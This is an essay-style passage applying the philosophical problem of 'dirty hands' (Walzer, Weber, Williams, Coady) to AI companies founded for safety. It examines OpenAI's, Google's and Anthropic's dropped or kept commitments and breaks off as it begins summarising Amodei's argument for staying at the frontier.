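# Dirty hands at AI companies founded for safety: when compromising to stay in the race is justified, how compromises accumulate, and whether they are reversed

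## What "dirty hands" means and why the question is asked of AI companies

Political philosophers say someone has dirty hands when they do what is best overall but commit a real moral wrong in doing it. Their examples mostly come from government and war, such as a minister who lies to protect a negotiation or a commander who kills bystanders to stop something worse. The question comes up for AI companies because some of the people who say that advanced AI might kill everyone are also building it. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to develop advanced AI.

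A safety-motivated company builds advanced AI and gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for existing. These companies work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies able to build them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, is the clearest case. OpenAI fit the description best when it was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2014, fits more loosely. Its founders took the dangers seriously early on, but their first aim was to build general AI. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, states its safety aim in its name.

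Such companies were founded on the reasoning that somebody will build this technology, so careful people should be among the first to do it. Acting on that reasoning has led them to weaken promises and take money from sources the founders once refused. People often call this hypocrisy, while others say the founders made a sensible trade and have nothing to answer for. The idea of dirty hands allows for a third view, that the trade was right but still wronged somebody, and that the people who made it still owe something.

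### Walzer's two cases

The modern debate goes back to *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973). The American political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader admits to filth and blood up to the elbows and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" Walzer's answer is no. He writes that an act of government may be exactly right in utilitarian terms (judged purely by its results) and still leave the man who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

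Walzer thinks politicians meet this problem more often than other people because they claim to act for everyone while also serving themselves, because they rule over others, and because they use or threaten violence. Decent people still go into politics, hoping to reform something, and compete with less scrupulous rivals. To win, they have to learn "how not to be good", which the Renaissance writer Niccolò Machiavelli offered to teach. Walzer allows that private life can dirty a person's hands too. Whether a private company may claim a politician's licence is a separate dispute, but the founders of AI companies, like the people in his examples, chose their positions. He suggests that most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, and that good people give up that right only for a reason.

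Walzer's first case is an election. A candidate with a history of keeping to his principles needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer who can deliver votes. In return, the boss wants contracts for school construction over the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides when they raise the deal and refuses to calculate what it would do for the campaign. Walzer finds this reluctance uninteresting if the candidate merely feels unclean about bargaining with such a man. But he may have reasons for it. Some of his supporters may back him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or of his own candidacy. He may fear that such deals will later stop him achieving the things he is running for, or he may simply think the deal dishonest. Someone at a safety-motivated company might have much the same worries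 about dropping a commitment in order to keep up with a rival.

Walzer says that people who think the election is important hope the candidate will overcome his scruples and make the deal, and that they want him in particular to make it because he has scruples. Walzer even says that the candidate's knowledge that he is doing wrong is how the rest of us know he is doing right. Taken literally, that is a bad argument. A scrupulous person can overestimate the importance of winning as easily as a cynic can, perhaps more easily, since he believes in the cause. His scruples do give some evidence that he did not make the deal lightly.

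The second case is much harsher. A politician wins office on a pledge to end a long colonial war he has always opposed, and flies to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. Terrorists are attacking the city. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in the city's apartment buildings. The bombs are set to go off within twenty-four hours. He orders the torture, although he believes torture is always wrong and said so angrily in his campaign.

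Walzer argues that this politician must do more than feel very bad. He contrasts him with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who fights in a just war and grieves at the killing. Augustine asked only for sadness because he did not think the soldier had done wrong. The politician, however, has committed a crime by his own standards. Walzer wants him to believe himself guilty, to say so, and perhaps to do penance. His willingness to do so is the only evidence he can give the public that he is both "not too good for politics" and good enough for it.

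In the torture case, the danger has a deadline, and the act is supposed to remove it directly. The candidate does wrong now to gain a position from which he hopes to do good later, and that good depends on his winning, governing well and not having changed in the meantime. A company that weakens a safeguard to stay at the frontier is making the candidate's kind of bargain, even when its leaders describe the stakes as if they faced a ticking bomb.

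### How an act can be right and wrong at once

Walzer asks what the candidate is guilty of if he did the right thing, and answers by working through three utilitarian replies, each of which would clear him of guilt.

The simplest reply is that people should judge each choice by its own circumstances and consequences. On this view, someone who does so carefully and in good faith may make a mistake but cannot commit a crime. Walzer thinks nobody's moral life is like this, because people share rules, sometimes find those rules in their way, and have to explain themselves to others when they break them.

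A more careful utilitarian accepts moral rules, but only as guidelines that summarize what has worked before. On this view, someone who breaks a rule in a hard case, after proper thought, has no reason to feel guilty and may even have reason to feel proud. Walzer objects by pointing to how people defend themselves when they break a rule, using a distinction from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. A justification typically denies fault, while an excuse typically admits it but claims there was no choice. Walzer finds both in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind". "I must be cruel" is the excuse, and the kindness to come is the justification, though it doesn't allow Hamlet to claim he was never cruel. Walzer concludes that a moral rule still stands when someone overrides it.

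The last reply concedes that guilt is useful. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that a good man will feel guilty about breaking a sound rule even when he ought to break it, and that this is good because people who feel guilt are slower to break rules. Walzer objects that anyone who accepts this account has learned that he is not guilty, and will tend to stop having the useful feeling. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed. Soldiers who think the execution is right are innocent, and the blanks spare them some pain. But a soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent, and takes part for some overriding political reason, would not be comforted by the blanks if he seriously held that belief.

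In a long footnote, Walzer discusses another view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and calls a "delayed utilitarianism". On this view, the actor cannot know yet whether he did wrong, because the good result clears him if it arrives, and he is a criminal if it never does. People often say something similar about AI companies, that the future will show whether they were right. Walzer replies that history cannot absolve anyone. Outcomes have many causes, including luck, and a good outcome does not undo the wrongs the actor did to people along the way.

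The moral remainder is whatever an actor still owes after committing a wrong that he was right to commit, such as guilt, an apology, repair or a penalty. Walzer mostly discusses guilt, but he notes that the philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested a duty to make reparations. Outsiders can more easily check whether someone has made reparations than whether he feels guilty.

Not everyone thinks Walzer's idea is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that his cases call for both an admission of fault and a justification of the same act. This blurs the distinction he took from Austin between excuse and justification, under which a fully justified act needs no excuse. Tamar Meisels, who writes on terrorism, keeps only the excuse. Another solution is to say that morality condemns the act, but something outside morality, usually called necessity,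 requires it and overrides morality. That removes the contradiction, though the view may still be false. The encyclopedia recalls an argument in the Belsen concentration camp between the diarist Hanna Levy-Haas and a professor, a fellow Marxist, who held that the need to survive had suspended morality there. She understood his view but rejected it because it would license betraying every principle one had in order to survive.

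### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

If people can be guilty of doing the right thing, what should happen to them? Walzer compares three traditions of thought and says each is partly right, though he cannot combine them.

Machiavelli represents the first. He says the founder of a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to the people, as Numa did, and "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer argues that the murder is still wrong, although readers often take Machiavelli to mean that good results make it right. If good results did make it right, nobody would need to learn how *not* to be good. Machiavelli judges policy by its results but still calls cruelty bad, and success excuses the prince only in the sense that people come to think the cruelty was worth it, or forget it. He promises nothing to the man who does bad things badly with the best of intentions. He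 also shows nothing of his hero's inner life, and the hero faces no penalty except the risk of failing.

The second tradition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose hero has an inner life and suffers greatly. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber set out two ways of being moral in politics. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction (the standard English translation has "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right in itself and leaves the results with God. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of what he does, and has to take into account that other people are often weak or foolish. Weber's example of conviction is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen his enemies and set back his own class. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity.

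Politicians and executives like to quote Weber's ethic of responsibility in their own favour, so the limits he placed on it matter. Weber denied that an ethic of conviction amounts to irresponsibility, or an ethic of responsibility to unprincipled opportunism. He also denied that responsibility settles the hard cases, since no ethics in the world can tell anyone when, or how far, a good end justifies a dangerous means. He thought people must answer for all the results of their actions, including their own corruption. Whoever uses violence as a means "lets himself in for the diabolic forces" in it, and a leader depends on followers he must keep rewarding, so he does not fully control what he achieves. Weber expected that after a victory the crusader's followers would usually become ordinary spoils-seekers.

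Weber also criticizes people of conviction, who he says tend to turn suddenly into prophets calling for one last act of force to end all force, much as German officers promised their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. Nine out of ten of those he has met strike him as windbags. But he closes by describing someone he finds "immensely moving", a mature person who feels deeply responsible for consequences, acts on that feeling, and at some point says, in Martin Luther's words, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The two ethics complete each other in such a person, and a person needs both to be fit for politics. Weber's ethic of responsibility therefore includes such a point. Walzer puts this passage in a footnote and complains, fairly, that Weber never suggests where the point might lie.

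Walzer's main complaint is about how Weber's hero suffers. The hero does what he must with a heavy heart, but no one else can know how much he suffers, because he alone decides how much he should. Walzer suspects such people of masochism, hypocrisy or both, though he says the suspicion is often wrong. He also thinks the suffering needs a limit, because the public should not want rulers who have lost their souls for good.

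So Walzer leans towards the third tradition, which he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*. Its heroes are terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill and then accept execution. Their crime and its penalty are both definite, and the penalty settles their guilt. Walzer thinks the play extreme but its underlying doctrine sensible, and compares it to civil disobedience, where people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. But politicians with dirty hands seldom face punishment, and Walzer can name no authority to punish them except the priest in the confessional. He still prefers Camus's view because it makes people imagine a penalty that fits the crime, which requires them to look closely at the crime. Philosophers disagree about whether such a penalty would be fair to someone who acted rightly.

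### The later retreat to supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer wrote that it is often right to get one's hands dirty in politics, but he later became much stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change began with his 1977 book on just war, where he defended the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. The bombers deliberately killed civilians, which was gravely immoral, but Walzer thought the bombing was justified until roughly the end of 1941 because a Nazi victory looked so likely and would have been so terrible. He called such a situation a supreme emergency, in which a danger is both near enough and grave enough that it may override the deepest moral prohibitions. He considered the bombing simply wrong once the danger of defeat had receded, and he thought the same of the atomic attacks on Japan. In a later essay he tied dirty hands to this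 test and ruled them out whenever "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake".

Neither of his original cases would meet this standard. The ward boss case falls far short, and even the bombs in the apartment buildings threaten hundreds of lives rather than an entire people.

Anyone applying Walzer to an AI company therefore has to say which version of his argument they are using. A broken promise in a good cause can count as dirty hands on the early version, but the later one requires a catastrophe. The danger that AI company leaders describe, human extinction, is certainly large enough for the later version. Walzer wrote that the end of a community's way of life would be the greatest loss imaginable "except for the destruction of humanity itself". How near that danger is remains in dispute. An AI company that invokes the emergency also faces a difficulty that Britain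 did not, because it proposes to meet the danger by building the technology that poses it. Bombing German cities did nothing to make a Nazi victory more likely.

Critics have attacked the doctrine from opposite sides. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, holds that no emergency can override the immunity of civilians. He finds Walzer's British example doubtful as history and flawed as strategy. Sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military, he argues, so military necessity can never require attacks on civilians. Michael Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks that Walzer defines a supreme emergency too narrowly. Neu argues that leaders already face one if they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. His version comes closer to the AI case, since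 nobody at these companies intends a catastrophe and some of them have publicly foreseen the possibility of one. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer by arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and fits Walzer's belief that morality has more than one source and that political communities have great value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most strongly criticizes Walzer's argument about the value of communities. Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, but people have survived foreign occupations that changed their way of life. It is also unclear why a state may kill innocent people to survive when a family may not, and Walzer admitted that he was not sure he could explain this.

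### Dilemmas, compromises and spattered hands

Walzer calls dirty hands a dilemma, and in everyday speech it is one. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for a choice in which the moral reasons against both options are equally strong and neither option is justified. In a case of dirty hands, one option is supposed to be necessary, and the puzzle is why choosing it still leaves the person morally tainted. An AI developer who cannot tell whether quitting or staying would be worse may face a moral dilemma in the narrow sense. A developer who says that staying is clearly right can't also call the choice a dilemma in that sense, and if staying involves a wrong, it is a case of dirty hands.

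Ordinary compromise also differs from dirty hands. Each party gives up some of what they want, often out of respect for the other side. In the encyclopedia's example, a politician gives an important ministry to a competent coalition partner instead of a better-qualified colleague. The colleague loses out, but nobody has acted immorally. The British philosopher Bernard Williams took a broader view of dirty hands, and his list of things that politics makes people do includes misleading statements, broken promises and temporary alliances with the distasteful. According to the encyclopedia, most of these are normally wrong but permissible in some circumstances, and regret is a poor test of wrongdoing because a parent can regret punishing a child without having done wrong.

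An AI company that hires more slowly than planned, or settles for half of a law it wanted, is making an ordinary compromise. Abandoning a public commitment that employees and regulators relied on is harder to classify. It may count as dirty hands, depending largely on what the company promised and to whom.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein uses the term "spattered hands" for another related case, in which someone's good work contributes to harm that other people do. Her example is aid agencies in eastern Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when refugees filled the camps and many of the killers came with them. The agencies ran the camps by the best methods they knew, but by that autumn, according to a study published by the US National Academies, they found they were employing mass murderers. Leaving would have meant abandoning people in need, while staying meant that their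 food and medicine would keep helping armed groups. Rubenstein argues that "dirty hands" misdescribes this situation, because the agencies contributed to harm done by others rather than intentionally doing harm themselves to prevent a greater one.

The distinction can count for or against a safety-motivated company. If it publishes safety research and a careless rival uses the work to build something more powerful, its hands are at most slightly dirty. But if it trains a system that its own leaders call dangerous, or breaks its word to keep pace, it cannot blame its rivals for the act, however much of the pressure they created.

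### Two ways to deny that there is a problem

Many philosophers think there is nothing here to explain. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, says that the politician did right because he chose the lesser of two evils. The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen, who called himself only a weak consequentialist, described the whole category as a conceptual confusion. He granted that the politician will "feel guilty" but denied that this makes him guilty. Some non-consequentialists reach the same conclusion. Threshold deontology holds that moral prohibitions apply until the stakes pass some very high level, beyond which the act is permissible and leaves no moral remainder. On these views, whether an AI company's compromises are justified depends on a forecast of whether staying at the frontier lowers the total danger. If it does, the company owes nobody an apology for what it did to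 stay there, and if it raises the danger, its leaders' anguish does not excuse them.

The other way to avoid the problem of dirty hands is absolutism. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all held that some acts are wrong whatever the circumstances, and someone who never does them never gets dirty hands. Absolutists usually keep the list of forbidden acts short, starting with the intentional killing of innocent people, and they can consider consequences in all other cases. To use their argument against AI companies, a critic would have to show that risking the lives of people who never agreed to it belongs on the list. That isn't obvious, since most absolutist prohibitions concern what a person intends, and the people building AI don't intend any deaths.

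Walzer replies that absolutists are in effect refusing to think about what it would mean for the heavens to fall. The answer most relevant to AI comes from the American philosopher Henry Shue, who once allowed that torture might be permissible in some extreme case but later withdrew the concession and called such reasoning a "dreamland". The ticking-bomb example assumes guarantees that no real official ever has: that there is a bomb, that this prisoner knows where it is, that torture will get the truth out of him in time, and that nothing else will. Shue held that no one in office should reason as though they were in such a case, though he did not prove that none could exist in theory.

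## What the companies promised and what they changed

A few decisions by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic come up often in arguments about dirty hands at AI companies. In each case, the company dropped or loosened a limit it had set for itself, usually in public. The companies mostly cited competition or money as their reasons. Anthropic also kept one limit under heavy pressure, during a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

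### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

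The promise had gaps from the start. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how close it was to success, and a company that believes it is in the lead never has to act on the promise. In the same Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI turned out, that it would need substantial resources, and that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research. So in 2018 OpenAI had already warned readers of some of the changes people later complained about.

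Five years later, when OpenAI set out its plans for AGI in February 2023, it still cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, to show that its structure gave it the right incentives.

The clause is missing from *Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 26 April 2026. Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause but doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the missing clause.

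OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor repeated its Charter's promise to step aside. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its restructured company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, a condition listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Desmarais (2026) therefore went a little too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Still, outsiders have little basis for predicting whether OpenAI would keep the promise.

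### OpenAI's change of structure

In 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit arm controlled by the original nonprofit and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI explained in its 2023 plans that without a cap it might have an incentive to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous".

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan in 2025 and completed a different restructuring on 28 October that year.

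The new arrangement made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and employees held the rest. OpenAI removed the cap on returns. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, gave the company's reasons in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the change simplified the structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", in the form of equity then worth about $130 billion.

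In return, the attorneys general won substantial concessions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described the concessions as ensuring that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions and called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission", though a substantial improvement on the first plan.

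The strength of the nonprofit's control depends on who exercises it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard from October 2026, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined that September, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement. The Foundation could sell its entire stake in the company and still control the company's board, because it holds a special class of share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

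No court has decided whether any of this broke a promise. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described the Foundation as formally in control of OpenAI, which in practice had become "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In September it ruled out doing so in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, as Curry reported in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (2026).

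Critics also emphasize that OpenAI deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed it when it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and dated the deletion to 2024, before the restructuring was complete. The shorter version is almost identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, and that sentence never contained "safely" either. The same edit removed a phrase about being unconstrained by any need to generate financial return, which had described a real feature of OpenAI.

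### Google's pledge on weapons

According to press reports and later interviews with DeepMind's founders, Google agreed when it bought DeepMind not to put the company's technology to military use and to have an ethics board oversee it. The companies never published the terms, and Google never disclosed who sat on the board. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

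In June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles in response to protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google pledged not to pursue certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

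On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, explained the revised principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer explicitly rules out building weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

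### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic never published a rule against taking money from Gulf governments, but it had acted as if one existed. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A fund owned by the United Arab Emirates bought the largest part of the stake. Later that year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them.

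In July 2025 *WIRED* published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said $100 billion or more in capital was available in the region, and argued that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

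Amodei did limit Anthropic to purely financial investments, ruling out any that gave the investors control or led the company to build its largest data centres in their countries. He saw a weakness in this limit, because investors who might put money into the next round have what he called "soft power". He planned to find out how much money Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such demands, and to refuse if investors made them. He also expected people to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

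Anthropic went ahead and accepted investment from the Gulf. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the next one in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules on what safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities were and set protections for each level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the central commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Other companies adopted similar policies, and GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European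 Union built on them.

Anthropic revised the policy several times without giving up that commitment. In October 2024, according to its own list of changes, it loosened its testing schedule from every three months to every six, after finishing one round of tests three days late. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that models no longer had to be secure against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to.

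Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much bigger change. The earlier policy had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes in the introduction that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

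Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone makes everyone worse off. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

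The gap between the two sets of measures is widest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full logs of its critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and an outside review of the results, but it writes that it can't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be. It also keeps some commitments that depend on competitors, including an aim to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

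The rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It also added public safety goals, though these are "not hard commitments". In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The same month it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

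At the end of November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's latest model and called for laws to slow the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay would last six weeks and could go on longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The press disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson described a later release, as did *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training. Either way, Anthropic slowed down alone, which it had said in February it could not promise to do, and it can end the delay when it likes.

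### A limit Anthropic kept

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were already used in defence intelligence. The contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people inside the United States. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic lift both limits. Anthropic publicly refused two days after the new RSP took effect. Amodei replied that today's AI is too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

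President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case went on, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. By the end of April, Anthropic had not lifted either limit.

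OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Altman said it ruled out the same two uses, but it let the military use the models for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. After an outcry and a boycott by some ChatGPT users, Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance.

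Some critics give Anthropic little credit for refusing two uses of its models. Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) that the company had already agreed to missile and cyber defence work, and that the armed forces used its models in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. He calls its position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". But a company can refuse two uses of its product without opposing war in general, just as a doctor can serve in an army and refuse to take part in interrogations. Rutter's complaint that private contracts are a poor way to decide how armies may use AI is more convincing.

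### Which of these changes are wrongs?

Bernard Williams distinguished two grades of wrongdoing in politics. His list of what politics makes people do covers only the lesser grade, which he called morally "disagreeable". It includes special pleading, sacrificing the interests of worthy people to those of unworthy people, and coercion up to blackmail. The worse grade is criminal, and he classed it as "violence". Most of the charges against the AI companies would fall in the lesser grade.

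C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, thinks lists like this include too much. He makes the same complaint about the philosopher Neil Levy, who counts making deals and distributing favours among the "dirty actions" of ordinary politics. Coady replies that many such actions are merely regrettable, and that whether they are immoral depends on what the deal is, how far the compromise goes, and how much damage it does.

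By that standard, several of the changes were probably not wrong. OpenAI harmed nobody by deleting "safely" from a sentence whose Charter version never included the word, or by publishing less research after warning that it would. Anthropic's late tests and longer testing schedule are a normal part of running a new policy. Even OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation is hard to condemn in itself, because the official who represents the charity's beneficiaries examined it for a year, won concessions and chose not to object. The loss of the cap on returns is more troubling, because OpenAI had offered the cap as protection against its own temptation to take risks, and that temptation presumably grew with the amount of money involved.

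The Gulf investment raises a question of complicity, or sharing in wrongs that other people commit. It fits Williams's "temporary coalition with the distasteful" almost exactly. The terms matter a lot under Coady's test. A minority stake gives a government profits, while a large data centre on its soil could give it some power over the technology, and Amodei drew his line between the two. So far the deal looks regrettable but not gravely wrong, unless the investors come to influence what Anthropic does. Google may have more to answer for, since it has given up its promise not to make weapons and may come to share responsibility for how they are used. But many people think that arming a democracy is not wrong, and for them Google's fault, if any, is that it broke its word.

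The charge of misleading people is strongest where a company kept the credit for a commitment after changing its position. It is hard to accuse Anthropic of this over the RSP, because it announced the change and explained it on the first page. Anthropic was less open about the Gulf money, since the public learned its reasons only from a leak. OpenAI promised to explain every change in its principles, but the document containing that promise left out its best-known commitment without saying so. It is fair to ask OpenAI whether that commitment still binds it, and the company could easily answer.

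Whether a company has broken a promise depends on who received the promise and who could release the company from it. The people who sold DeepMind could perhaps waive the conditions they had set, and one of them, Hassabis, defended Google's new principles. But he could not waive the 2018 pledge on behalf of employees who had taken or kept jobs because of it. OpenAI has not broken its promise to assist a rival as long as no project clearly meets the conditions in that promise. OpenAI denies that it promised to stay a nonprofit, and the court did not rule on that question.

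Anthropic's promise to pause is the clearest case of the four. Its defenders point out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and that earlier versions warned it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. This defence has some merit, but by Anthropic's own account, that situation had not arisen when it made the change. And if Anthropic was free to drop the commitment as soon as keeping it looked like a disadvantage, the commitment never gave outsiders the protection it seemed to offer. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of that promise have a reasonable complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

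The most serious charge, that a company endangers people without their consent, is not on Williams's list. Anthropic promised in its earlier RSP to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level, but the current RSP allows it to go ahead above that level if its competitors do.

Coady discusses an argument of this kind from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does will "make himself a prey to others", and so has no duty to keep them. Coady replies that this makes most sense for duties that rest on agreement. Other duties still hold when people around us ignore them, and the duty not to endanger strangers is surely one of these. Hobbes's argument might therefore excuse Anthropic for withdrawing a promise that its rivals never matched, but it would not by itself excuse the added danger. To justify that danger,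 Anthropic needs its other claim, that a careful developer who stopped alone would leave everyone less safe. That claim depends on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

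## The view that staying at the frontier is the responsible choice

Anthropic's leaders have defended that forecast at length. They also make the bigger claim that a careful company at the frontier changes how its rivals behave, so the world is safer with it in the race.

### Amodei's argument

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei traces this view back to his own doubts about whether to work in AI at all. He started out as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually do more than anything else to speed up medicine. He soon came to think it would be dangerous too. People around him talked as though building AI meant rolling "grim cosmic dice", with some fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thought the chance depended on what developers and governments did, so he had to ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Taken together with his other essays from 2026, his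 argument has four premises:

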